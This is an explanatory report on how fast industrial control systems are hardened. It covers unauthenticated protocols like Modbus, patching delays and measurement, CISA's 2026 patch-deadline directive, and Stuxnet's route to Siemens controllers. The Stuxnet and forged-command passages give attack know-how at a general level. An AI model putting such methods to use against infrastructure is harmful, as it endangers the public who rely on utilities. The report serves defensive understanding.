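# How fast industrial control systems and critical infrastructure have been hardened against cyberattack

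## What are industrial control systems, and what does it mean to harden them?

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that run a physical process, such as pumping water, switching electric power or moving oil through a pipeline. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as a large building's heating and door locks. Engineers use the term OT to distinguish these systems from office information technology (IT), which handles e-mail, accounts and records. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, from dams to health care, and reports that all of them use OT.

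Much of this equipment originally had no computers. Manufacturers first replaced mechanical and analogue controls with digital ones, then replaced isolated networks and proprietary hardware with cheap Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless links. A utility could now monitor distant sites from one desk, but attackers could also reach its machinery. Hardening means any lasting change that makes a system harder to break into or misuse. How quickly a system can be hardened depends a good deal on how the equipment works and how it receives commands.

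### From the operator's screen to the pump

Suppose a town's storage tank is running low. An operator in the control room sees the level on a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen used to monitor and control a process, and raises the set point, which is the level the tank should hold. The HMI sends the new set point to a server running SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that oversees many controllers spread over a wide area. The server then sends it by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to a pumping station some kilometres away.

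A programmable logic controller (PLC) at the station receives it. A PLC is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or breakers. Its program compares the measured level in the tank with the set point and starts the pump if the level is too low. The sensor keeps sending measurements as the water rises, and the PLC stops the pump at the target level. The sensor, controller and pump form a control loop, which can keep running locally if the link to the control room fails. The server polls the station at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples, and updates the operator's screen.

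Two more machines matter for security. A data historian stores the measurements, which managers in the office also want to see. An engineering workstation holds the software engineers use to write and load the PLC's program, so whoever controls the workstation can change the program as well as the set point. Field sites often also have a remote-access link for diagnosis and repair. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically add a safety system that shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a limit. Designers used to keep this system completely separate from the controls, but some newer products connect the two.

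Engineers commonly sort these parts into levels using the Purdue model, which runs from the physical process up to the enterprise network (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025, *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*).

| Level | Function | In the water example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Physical process | Tank, pump, level sensor |
| 1 | Direct control | PLC at the pumping station |
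| 2 | Supervision | HMI and SCADA server |
| 3 | Site operations | Historian, engineering workstation |
| 4 | Enterprise network | Office computers, billing, e-mail |

The operator's command starts at level 2 and ends at level 0. An intruder often starts by breaking into an office computer at level 4 and works down. Designers who follow the model therefore put a buffer network between levels 3 and 4 so that no traffic crosses directly. Real installations don't fit the model as neatly, and a remote-access link to a pumping station can bypass most of the levels.

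### Why a controller accepts a stranger's command

The message to the PLC may well travel in Modbus, a protocol that the manufacturer Modicon developed in 1979. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) still lists it among the most widely adopted protocols in industry. On a serial line, a Modbus message has four parts: the address of the receiving device, a function code that states the operation, the data, and an error check. The error check catches bits garbled by noise, but no part of the message proves who sent it. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1a* (2004) also allows every type of device on the network, whether PLC, HMI or motor drive, to start a remote operation. A stranger's laptop that can reach the PLC can therefore send the same bytes as the operator's screen, with the same effect on the pump. In 2024, according to Rodda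 and Mavroudis, the malware FrostyGoop injected Modbus commands and cut off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings.

Specialists call such a device insecure by design because it carries out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Patching a single flaw therefore doesn't make it safe. Leaving out that check was reasonable when commands travelled over a cable that never left the building. Organisations that maintain several of these protocols acknowledge in the OPC Foundation's *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026) that security was not a primary aim of many designs, and that many installations still lack authentication.

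The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* include a secure variant that wraps ordinary Modbus in TLS, the encryption used on websites, and uses digital certificates so that both ends can identify each other. Secure versions of some industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but adoption has stayed low. To find out why, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) interviewed operators in five sectors, including water, and published the results in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. In electrical substations, certain protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that old processors could not do the cryptography in time. They also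 worried that an expired certificate might block a safety message.

Part of the trouble was that people confused signing, which proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, with encryption, which hides the contents. Signing alone would stop the forged pump command, and it leaves the traffic readable for the engineers who troubleshoot it.

### How operational technology differs from office IT

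NIST sets the two side by side, and the contrasts explain much of the difficulty.

| | Office IT | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| Service life | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |
| Downtime | Restarting is acceptable | Outages need planning days or weeks ahead |
| Software changes | Prompt, often automatic | Thorough testing by vendor and operator, then gradual installation |
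| Support | Several possible suppliers | Usually a single vendor |
| Main consequences of failure | Delayed business | Loss of life, environmental damage, wrecked equipment, lost production |

An office computer installs a software update overnight, and if the update fails, an employee loses a morning. For the pumping station, the vendor has to test the same update against its control software, and the utility has to test it again. The utility then picks a day when the tank holds enough water to cover the outage, and may have to send an engineer to a remote site. The PLC may have too little memory or computing power for added security functions. Its vendor may have stopped issuing patches, or may withdraw support from a customer who installs another company's security product. NIST also rules out any security measure that impairs safety. Operators therefore have some good reasons to move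 slowly, and a late patch does not by itself prove neglect.

### Patching, replacing and separating

Patching installs a corrected version of a device's software or, in a PLC, of its firmware, the controller's built-in software. It closes known flaws, such as a bug that lets an outsider run their own program on the controller. An attacker must then find a new flaw, which takes more time and skill. Patching a bug does not stop the forged pump command, because the command exploits no bug. Parsons similarly says in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems* that patching does not fully protect against attackers who use a plant's own tools and functions. Where downtime or safety rules out a patch, he recommends compensating controls, which are protections around a device that cannot be fixed directly, such as a firewall rule that blocks the dangerous message.

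Operators can harden a system by replacing its legacy controllers, which are those still in use even though they predate modern security features or their maker no longer supports them. If a controller's hardware cannot run authentication, replacing it is the only way to remove the insecure design. For example, Siemens added encryption and authentication to the protocol of its S7 controllers in 2014. The S7-1200 and S7-1500 lines could use the new version, but the older S7-300 could not, so S7-300 owners who want that protection have to buy another controller.

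A new controller can have security problems too. Rodda and Mavroudis point out that one later firmware version of the S7-1200 contained flaws that could let an attacker bypass authentication, so the replacement also needs patching. Its security functions may also be switched off. EtherNet/IP, another common protocol, runs without authentication until the owner enables an extension. And if the new PLC has to communicate with a twenty-year-old HMI, it may have to keep accepting the old protocol.

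Separation leaves the devices as they are and limits who can reach them. Its main form is segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in to one part does not give access to the others. Operators segment networks with firewalls, or with one-way gateways that let measurements out and nothing in. Separation also includes ending internet exposure, where anyone on the public internet can reach a control device. Rodda and Mavroudis consider restricting public access the most straightforward measure and potentially the most effective, but they note that the perimeter is a single point of failure, with defenceless devices behind it. An intruder who takes over an engineering workstation connected to both the office and the plant can stop the pump as easily as before the separation.

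Traffic may also stay unprotected. Some operators wrap old protocols in a secure tunnel between two gateways, but the traffic is unprotected beyond the gateways. Others filter incoming connections at a firewall but send their own commands over the internet unencrypted. *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis* (Barbieri, Conti and colleagues, 2020) sampled traffic for 31 days at an internet exchange in north-eastern Italy and found that 75.6% of the control-system hosts it identified communicated without encryption or integrity protection.

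Because each measure has such gaps, NIST advises operators to layer several, so that the failure of one does limited harm. This makes hardening difficult to measure with any single count. For example, a count of unpatched controllers overstates the danger at a plant whose control network is well separated from other networks, and a count of firewalls understates it if the PLCs behind them accept commands from anyone.

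### How to state a pace

The simplest measure of hardening is the share of devices still vulnerable a given time after a flaw is published. If N(0) devices had the flaw at the start and N(t) still have it after time t, the share is S(t) = N(t)/N(0). Researchers often don't know N(0). Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 exposed controllers of one Rockwell Automation model with a flaw that was more than seven years old, and concluded that most affected owners had never patched. But their scan covered a single point in time and could not count controllers that owners had since retired or taken off the internet. It is therefore better evidence that some controllers stay vulnerable for years than of how quickly the vulnerable share falls.

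A half-life is the time it takes for half of a vulnerable population to disappear. If owners fix devices at a constant rate, meaning the same proportion of the remaining vulnerable devices in each period, the share still vulnerable after time t is S(t) = 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life. With a half-life of one year, 50% remain vulnerable after one year, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. Half-lives make flaws and sectors easy to compare, but the assumption of a constant rate is probably wrong for control systems. For example, if owners patch 60% of a fleet's devices at an even pace during the first year and never patch the rest, the half-life is ten months, but 40% of the devices stay vulnerable permanently.

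Controllers' service life, which NIST puts at 10 to 15 years, gives a rough baseline for how quickly insecure ones will be replaced. If their ages are evenly spread, owners replace them only when they wear out, and every new controller is secure, half of the insecure controllers will be gone in 5 to 7.5 years and the rest in 10 to 15.

Time from order to compliance is the time between a government or regulator demanding a change and operators completing it. It reflects how quickly institutions act more than how quickly machines can be changed. The result depends on whether the count starts when the authority publishes the order or when the order takes legal effect, and whether it ends when an operator reports compliance or when an inspector confirms it. A company that finishes on the deadline shows that the deadline was achievable, but provides little evidence of how fast it could have finished.

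### The limits of the evidence

Many of the available figures come from companies that sell security products or training. Rodda and Mavroudis quote a survey by Fortinet, a firewall maker, that found the share of businesses with remote access to their OT rose from 40% in 2022 to 54% in 2024. Parsons, who teaches for the training company SANS, cites a SANS survey in which 34% of respondents said they apply vendor-validated patches on a planned schedule. Such surveys rely on self-reporting, and people who respond may care more about security than those who don't. The 34% figure also doesn't show how many devices get patched or how late.

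Other companies publish what they observe on their customers' networks, which is an advantage over relying on opinions. But an operator that buys monitoring has a security budget and someone to spend it, and a small water utility may have neither, so these findings probably make the industry as a whole look more secure than it is.

Internet scans avoid both problems but can overcount industrial devices. The crudest method counts open ports, the numbered entry points that particular protocols normally use. Mladenov and colleagues found that this yields about 23 times as many hosts as a method that requires a proper reply in an industrial protocol. Even a proper reply may come from a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a control device to record attacks. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) describes decoys at a Japanese research institution that were probably real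 Mitsubishi hardware with no industrial process attached. An observer could recognise such a decoy only by checking whether its sensor readings respond to its commands.

Decoys can make a fall in the number of exposed hosts look like a rise. Mladenov and colleagues counted about 140,000 exposed hosts in April 2024 and about 150,000 in January 2025, but the share of suspected decoys grew from 15% to 25%. Without the suspected decoys, the count fell from about 119,500 to roughly 112,500, though the later figure is calculated from rounded numbers. They inferred which hosts were decoys from signs such as an address in a data centre or an unusual number of open ports, and could confirm only a handful with the operators.

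Scans also miss devices. Barbieri and colleagues compared their Italian traffic with listings on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shodan listed under 2% of the hosts they saw exchanging industrial traffic, and they saw only 7% of the hosts it listed exchange any. Their sample kept one packet in 4,096 and covered a single region for a month, so they may have missed hosts that send little traffic. Still, a device behind a firewall will generally not appear in a scan. Patching rates from scans therefore reflect only owners who left a controller open to the internet, and those owners are probably less careful than others.

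## How quickly are known flaws in control systems patched?

Some owners patch a control device within weeks of learning about a flaw, while others leave the flaw unpatched for seven years or more even though a fix is available. In a plant that can rarely stop, most of the delay comes after the vendor releases the patch.

### From disclosure to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in the pumping station's PLC that lets an outsider run their own program on it. She reports it to the manufacturer, which publishes an advisory listing the affected models and firmware versions and the steps owners should take. The flaw also gets a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so engineers usually call a listed flaw a CVE.

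In the best case, the manufacturer releases corrected firmware on the same day as the advisory, but sometimes the advisory comes first. In September 2025, Siemens disclosed several flaws in its SINEC OS software while it was still preparing some of the fixes, and it recommended countermeasures for the products that had no fix, according to CERT@VDE's *Bulletins* (2025).

The PLC is often part of a larger control system that another company built and supports. The utility then waits for that company to confirm that the new firmware works with everything else. TXOne Networks, a security company, surveyed 150 executives for its 2024 report, and 41% of their organisations delayed patching until vendor support was available (SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*). Firmware for hazardous processes may also need a safety certificate, which adds another wait.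 Eric Byres, who invented a widely used industrial firewall, explains in aDolus' *The Wretched State of OT Firmware Patching* that certification is expensive and that manufacturers often don't certify every version. Owners may have to skip several patches until the next certified one.

The utility then runs its own tests on the patch. In the TXOne survey, 55% of respondents said they try patches in a controlled environment first, and 44% said they install them in phases. The drug maker AstraZeneca estimated in 2006 that safe patching took 34 working days, or nearly seven weeks, from a patch's release to its installation on the most critical device. That estimate is old and comes from a single company, but few others have estimated how long this step takes.

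Finally, the utility needs an outage. A controller normally has to restart to load the patched code into its memory, and many processes can't tolerate a restart. *ICSPatch* (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2023) proposes a way to patch a controller's memory while it runs, but operators usually still wait for an outage. Nearly 60% of TXOne's respondents patch during planned downtime. Byres writes that where stopping is very costly, operators typically schedule patches in an annual or biannual maintenance cycle, so the whole process can take years.

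Waiting for an outage can account for most of the delay in installing a patch. Let T be the time needed for approval and testing, and C the time between outages. If patches are equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle, the average delay is T + C/2 and the longest is T + C. With AstraZeneca's seven weeks as a rough value for T, a plant with one outage a year takes 7.6 months on average and 13.6 months at worst. A plant with an outage every quarter takes about 3 months on average. Even if approval and testing took no time, the plant with one outage a year would still take 6 months on average. Writing patches faster, with AI or otherwise, would not shorten these delays, which are measured from the patch's release.

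Attackers may not need that long. *Examining Public ICS/OT Exploits* (2021), by the industrial security company Dragos, found that the first public exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, typically appeared within 30 days of disclosure, when AstraZeneca would still have been testing. However, Dragos knew of only 10% of the public exploits being used in real attacks, though it believed the true share was higher.

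### How many devices get patched in 60 days

Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, measured patching by using Shodan to track more than 100,000 internet-exposed devices over time. Many devices send their firmware version to a scanner when it connects, so repeated scans can show when an owner installs a newer version.

Fewer than 30% of the devices were patched within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. If the share was close to 30%, that is surprisingly high for equipment that can be patched only during outages.

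If every owner needed seven weeks for testing and then waited for an annual outage, only about 3% of devices would have the patch after 60 days. With quarterly outages, about 12% would. Many of the exposed devices probably don't run processes that are hard to stop. For example, Rodda and Mavroudis found that solar charge controllers, which an owner can restart at night, were among the most common exposed devices that identified themselves over Modbus. Their scans also covered protocols for lighting and heating in buildings. The 60-day figure may therefore overstate how fast power stations and water works patch. However, owners who expose their devices are probably less careful than average, which would bias the figure the other way.

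Wang and colleagues also proposed a model to forecast patching. One standard tool for forecasts of this sort is the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to predict how a new product spreads and which can describe the spread of a patch too. Let F be the share of owners who have already patched. In its basic form, the model is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here (1 − F) is the share of owners who have yet to patch, and p is the rate at which they patch on their own, for instance after reading the advisory. The term qF represents imitation, and it grows as more owners patch. For example, a utility might install the firmware after hearing that a neighbour did so without trouble.

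Take 1,000 controllers with p = 0.10 and q = 0.30 per month, values invented for illustration. In the beginning F is 0, so owners patch at a rate of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 devices a month. When a third have patched, the rate is (0.10 + 0.30 × 1/3) × 2/3, or about 133 devices a month. This is the peak, which comes a little before the end of the third month. After that the pace falls because few unpatched devices remain. Starting from F = 0, the equation has the solution

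F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The table compares this case with two variations: one without imitation, and one in which 40% of owners never patch and the rest follow the original curve.

| Devices patched out of 1,000 | After 2 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 235 | 715 | 968 |
| No imitation (q = 0) | 181 | 451 | 699 |
| 40% of owners never patch | 141 | 429 | 581 |

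After two months, the number of vulnerable devices differs by less than 100 across the three cases. After a year, 32 devices are still vulnerable in one case and 419 in another. A 60-day measurement is therefore a poor guide to how many devices will stay vulnerable, which matters more to an attacker who is willing to wait.

The basic Bass model assumes that everyone patches eventually, which seems to be wrong for control systems. If owners kept patching 30% of the remaining vulnerable devices every 60 days, 11% would still be vulnerable after a year and fewer than one in a million after seven years. Yet Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 controllers of a single model with a seven-year-old flaw.

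### Controllers with ten-year-old firmware

Those 1,200 controllers are newer versions of Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1400. Every first-generation MicroLogix 1400 in the scans also appeared vulnerable to a flaw that lets an outsider run code on it. Rodda and Mavroudis counted nearly 200 more devices whose owners had not installed a patch available since July 2021. They evidently left the 1,200 out of that count, though those controllers run even older firmware and also have the flaw that the patch fixes.

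Siemens owners did better, but about half of the S7 devices in the scans were unpatched. Part of the difference may be due to the manufacturers. At the time of the study, Rockwell did not appear to have issued a warning about the flaw. It also still offered a download of firmware version 21.06, which lacks the July 2021 patch, so an owner who updated could have installed a vulnerable version.

These results cover only a few brands because most devices don't reveal enough to tell whether they have been patched. Only about a fifth of the Modbus devices returned any identifying information, and nearly all of those left out the firmware version.

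Patching looks no better in data from inside plants. Byres's company aDolus and Microsoft examined the firmware of PLCs at Microsoft's customers and found that 60% ran versions with eight or more exploitable CVEs, even though updates had been available for over ten years. The firmware released before 2012 had roughly 11 such flaws, while a version from 2012 had about 2. aDolus sells software for tracking vulnerabilities, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But the data are observed firmware versions, which are better evidence than survey answers, and they cover devices that no internet scan could reach.

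Ten years is much longer than any testing programme or maintenance cycle requires. Even a plant that shuts down only every other year would have had about five chances to install the update. Reluctance to shut down explains a delay of months, or perhaps a couple of years, but owners who wait longer must have other reasons.

### Why owners leave patches uninstalled

In TXOne's survey, 85% of organisations said they do not patch regularly, and a majority install patches quarterly or less often. The most common reason was a lack of staff or expertise (48%), followed by fear of disruption or downtime (47%) and a lack of vendor support or patch testing (43%).

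The 85% may well include plants that install patches once a year during their outage, which for some processes is the fastest safe schedule, so it is not the share that never patches. It also isn't directly comparable with the 34% in the SANS survey who patch on a planned schedule, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. TXOne also recommends virtual patching, in which a security device on the network blocks attacks on a flaw that remains in the controller, and security companies sell such devices.

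Byres calls slow patching more of a people problem than a technical one, and blames lack of awareness, procrastination and the habit of leaving alone whatever still works. Rodda and Mavroudis suggest that manufacturers don't tell some owners about flaws. Both explanations fit the ten-year-old firmware better than downtime does.

Operators have reason to fear that patching will disrupt their systems. Tofino Security's *Patching for SCADA and ICS Security* warns them that careless patching can cause worse problems than the flaws it fixes. A manager who delays a patch is responding to the more visible risk. At a water utility with one control engineer, a failed update can stop the supply that day, while the attack it was meant to prevent may never come.

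### More flaws to fix, and few alternatives to a patch

Operators also have far more flaws to deal with than they used to. The security company Forescout (2026) counted 67 advisories on industrial control systems in 2011, covering 103 CVEs, and 508 in 2025, covering 2,155 CVEs. Operators now have to check nearly ten advisories a week against a list of their plant's equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities Hit Record Highs* (2026) reports that the average severity score of an advisory also rose, from 6.44 out of 10 in 2010 to above 8 in 2024 and 2025.

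By these totals, the work of patching has grown about sevenfold if one counts advisories, or twentyfold if one counts CVEs. This doesn't show that the equipment has become less secure, because the totals depend on how many researchers look for flaws and how readily manufacturers publish them. A flaw found in 2025 may also have been in the product since 2005.

The number of advisories published without a fix is harder to establish. In a count from the 2010s, Kaspersky Lab found that about 85% of published flaws had fixes and the rest were unpatched or only partly fixed (Dark Reading's *ICS Mess*). The count does not separate fixes available at publication from later ones. CISA's advisories alone can't answer the question either. Since January 2023, the agency has not updated its notices on Siemens products after the first version, according to the notices reprinted by CERT@VDE, so later fixes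 appear only on Siemens's own site. An operator who reads only the CISA notice could conclude that no patch exists.

When a patch is missing or has to wait, the operator needs another form of protection. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) studied how often vendors describe such alternatives. Their team of eight analysts looked for a workaround, such as a setting that disables the vulnerable function, for each of the nearly 1,400 entries in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used.

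| What the vendor provided | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| No advisory | 11.3% |
| Advisory without a workaround or mitigation | 70.4% |
| Advice too general to apply | 5.0% |
| Specific workaround or mitigation | 13.4% |

The catalogue mostly covers office and server software, and the team classed only two entries as industrial control software, so the 13.4% does not describe PLC makers. It still matters to plants because HMIs and engineering workstations run ordinary operating systems and browsers. The team estimated that 65.4% of the entries could plausibly occur in OT, but based this on product categories assigned by a language model and did not inspect any plants.

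To fill the gap, they derived 252 workarounds for 198 flaws from descriptions of the exploits. Network segmentation was the most common. This suggests that operators often have a workaround even when the vendor names none. But they rated the workarounds' effectiveness by judgement and left laboratory tests for later work.

Accounts differ on whether operators use such protections. In TXOne's survey, 46% of respondents said they apply compensating controls when no patch is available. Byres doubts that the owners of the ten-year-old firmware did so, since compensating controls usually take more effort to set up and maintain than a patch.

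### A three-day deadline for federal agencies

CISA (2026) issued a binding operational directive on 10 June that requires US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. The directive replaced a scheme that required agencies to fix all known exploited flaws promptly. CISA made the change partly because attackers' use of AI might shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack.

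CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline with four questions. Is the device publicly exposed? Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it? And does the exploit give total or only partial control? The answers produce sixteen combinations, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists in full:

| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
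|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 3 days* | 3 days | 3 days* | 14 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 3 days* | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

*The agency must also check whether an attacker has already broken in.

Suppose an agency applied this table to a PLC with a flaw that gives total control and that attackers could exploit automatically, but haven't yet. The agency has three days if the PLC is open to the internet, or 60 if it takes the PLC off the internet. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that deadlines can change in this way. But once attackers start to use the flaw and it enters the catalogue, the deadline is three days whether or not the PLC is exposed.

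The accompanying guidance sets even shorter deadlines for the most urgent cases. It recommends that agencies identify affected systems within 2 hours of a flaw's entry in the catalogue, and save evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours. A plant that follows the patch cycle described above would hardly have begun its tests by then. The guidance suits servers that an administrator can restart remotely, but a PLC that needs vendor approval and an outage could meet the patching deadline only if the operator cut the approval and testing short.

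Utilities don't have to comply with the directive. It binds federal civilian agencies, excludes national security systems, and applies to contractors only through their contracts. CISA "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to adopt it, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals. Power companies in North America have separate binding rules on patching.

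It is also too early to tell whether the agencies will meet the deadlines. Ground News' *CISA Directive Revamps How Agencies Prioritize Vulnerable Systems* reports that they have 180 days to do so, which would end in early December 2026 if the count starts on the day of issue. Tod Beardsley, a vice president at the security company runZero, has questioned whether a three-day pace is feasible. Recent performance somewhat supports his doubts. Paubox reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, with a median time of 43 days. Those organisations were dealing mainly with office IT, which is easier to patch than control systems.

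CISA says few flaws will need patching within three days. At one large agency it examined, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into that group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Control engineers could sort flaws the same way even if they could never meet the deadlines, because it would let them use scarce outage time on the small number of urgent flaws.

### Does patching matter if the device obeys anyone?

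Ordinary Modbus doesn't authenticate commands, so fixing a bug in a PLC that uses it won't stop an attacker from sending the PLC a forged command to run a pump. An engineer might reasonably ask why the utility should shut down a pumping station to install the patch.

Updates don't remove all the bugs. In data from Microsoft's customers, installing the latest firmware everywhere would raise the share of PLCs without exploitable CVEs from 4% to only 40%. At the end of OT:ICEFALL, a year-long project on flaws in OT products, Forescout also concluded that vendors often release low-quality patches, and that several incomplete ones had led researchers to new vulnerabilities.

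But a bug can let an attacker do more than switch the pump on and off with forged Modbus commands. An attacker who can run their own program on the PLC may be able to stay there unnoticed and attack other machines from it. Dragos found that the most common effect of public exploits was to let attackers move further into a control network and remain there, so fixing such bugs limits how far an intruder can get.

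Updates can also remove part of the insecure design. Byres points out that most PLCs now offer a secure way to communicate, but only with current firmware. For example, Rodda and Mavroudis report that the S7-1200 needs firmware 4.0 or later to use Siemens's secure protocol. Owners who refuse every update because the protocol is insecure may therefore miss the one that secures it.

The objection is weakest for the machines between the attacker and the PLC. A firewall or remote-access gateway checks who is connecting, and a bug in it may let an attacker through. If the PLC behind it accepts commands from anyone, the whole station depends on that check, so patching the gateway is more urgent. It is also often easier. SANS notes that patching site servers and the buffer network above them may be less disruptive if operators can keep running the process from screens at lower levels. A utility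 with one engineer would therefore do better to patch its gateway this week and leave the PLC until the next outage, provided the PLC can be reached only through the gateway.

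## How long do insecure controllers stay in service, and what changed after Stuxnet?

NIST estimates that a controller usually stays in service for 10 to 15 years, but some equipment lasts much longer. Daniel dos Santos, head of security research at Forescout's Vedere Labs, told Infosecurity Magazine that some devices have been in the ground for 30 years and are on a network without anyone realising it. An insecure design can therefore stay in use for decades after its weakness becomes public. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed the Siemens S7-300, a widely used PLC, to sabotage a process. Siemens kept selling the S7-300 for another 15 years.

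### How Stuxnet reached the controllers

Stuxnet reportedly destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant, Representative Andrew Garbarino told a US congressional hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026). The extent of the damage is uncertain. Langner (2011), who analysed the worm, wrote that its code shows what the attackers intended but can't confirm what happened at Natanz.

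Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reconstructs the worm's likely route to the controllers. Engineers program S7 controllers from Windows computers running Siemens software called STEP 7, and many of those computers are not on a network. The worm could reach them on a removable drive, because a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files let it start automatically. It spread within a plant's network through a flaw in the Windows print service and an older flaw that Microsoft had described in a 2008 bulletin. It also used a built-in password to log in to the database of WinCC, Siemens's operator-screen software, and it copied itself into STEP 7 project files, so opening an infected project on another computer infected that computer.

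On a computer with STEP 7, Stuxnet replaced the file that passes program code between the computer and the PLC. The replacement forwarded most requests to the original file but intercepted 16 of its 109 functions, including those that read and write code. This let the worm add its own code to the PLC and hide it from engineers.

Stuxnet altered only S7-315-2 controllers, a model in the S7-300 range, and only those running at least 33 frequency converters (drives that set the speed of motors) from two particular manufacturers. It monitored the converters for about 13 days, waited another two hours and then sent them its own commands. Symantec also found apparently disabled or unfinished code for the larger S7-417. Langner considered the S7-417 code much more important for the security of control systems in general, and the S7-315 code simple by comparison.

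*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an earlier version of Stuxnet that was in circulation as early as November 2007, about two and a half years before the first public report. That version was meant to close valves in the enrichment plant.

According to Symantec, Stuxnet attacked the S7-315 without exploiting a bug in the PLC itself. The worm loaded its code the same way an engineer would, and the PLC ran it.

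### What the vendors fixed, and how quickly

VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. The table shows how long each fix took from that date.

| Weakness | Fix available | Time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| Windows shortcut files | 2 August 2010 | 46 days |
| Windows print service | 14 September 2010 | 89 days |
| WinCC's built-in password | During 2010 | Up to 6.5 months |
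| STEP 7 project folders | During 2011 | 6.5 to 18.5 months |
| S7-300 runs code without checking who sent it | None for existing controllers | – |

Microsoft patched the shortcut and print flaws fairly quickly once Stuxnet was public, but other people had known about both for much longer. According to Symantec, other malware used the shortcut flaw in November 2008, 20 months before the patch, and a security magazine published details of the print flaw in April 2009, 17 months before its patch. Stuxnet also used two other Windows flaws to gain higher privileges on a computer, and these were still unpatched when the US government issued CISA's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* in 2010.

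Siemens had to change how its software worked. Users could not change or disable the WinCC password, according to CISA's *Siemens WinCC Insecure SQL Server Authentication*, so the company removed it and switched to Windows logins. CISA's *Siemens SIMATIC STEP 7 DLL Vulnerability* explains that the STEP 7 update rejects program files placed in a project folder. ICS-CERT (2012), then the US government's response team for control systems, published its advisory on the STEP 7 flaw on 23 July 2012, at least six months after the fix.

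The table shows how fast vendors produced fixes, but plants may have installed them much later. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60% of them in Iran. It expected similar worms to keep spreading through unpatched machines.

All of these fixes apply to Windows computers. They closed the routes that Stuxnet took to the PLC, but an attacker who found another route could still load code onto an S7-300.

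### The next controllers and their flaws

Siemens launched the S7-1200 in 2009 and the S7-1500 in 2012, according to Industry Insider's *Siemens SIMATIC PLC Controllers*. It introduced public-key cryptography for both families in early 2013, according to a Siemens security bulletin. With public-key cryptography, a device can prove its identity using a private key that it keeps secret. Another account dates the secure version of the controllers' protocol to 2014, perhaps because it counts from a later firmware version.

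Siemens built one private key into all the controllers of a product family because, by its account, practical ways to distribute and manage separate keys did not yet exist for industrial use. Anyone who extracted the key from one controller could therefore take full control of every controller in that family. Process Online's *Claroty reveals critical vulnerability in Siemens PLCs and TIA Portal* (2022) reports that researchers at the security company Claroty extracted the key almost ten years after the design came out. Siemens disclosed the flaw on 11 October 2022, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, in *Weak Key Protection Vulnerability in SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* (2022).

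Newer versions give each device its own password and encrypt its communication using TLS, according to Duo's *Hardcoded Private Key Leads to Full Control of Some Siemens PLCs*. An owner has to update both the controller's firmware and the engineering project to get this protection, so a plant that replaced its S7-300s in 2014 to gain authentication needed another outage eight years later to keep it. Even with the shared key, though, the newer controllers are probably harder to attack than an S7-300, which can't use the secure protocol.

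Newer controllers also contain more software that can have bugs. BeyondMachines' *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 CPU Family has 63 Vulnerabilities, no current fix available* lists flaws that came from third-party components such as OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Every affected product was a version of one model, the 1518 MFP, so the problem was narrower than the headline suggests. Owners of that model had no patch when the list came out, and Siemens advised them to isolate the controller from other networks.

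### From launch to the last spare part

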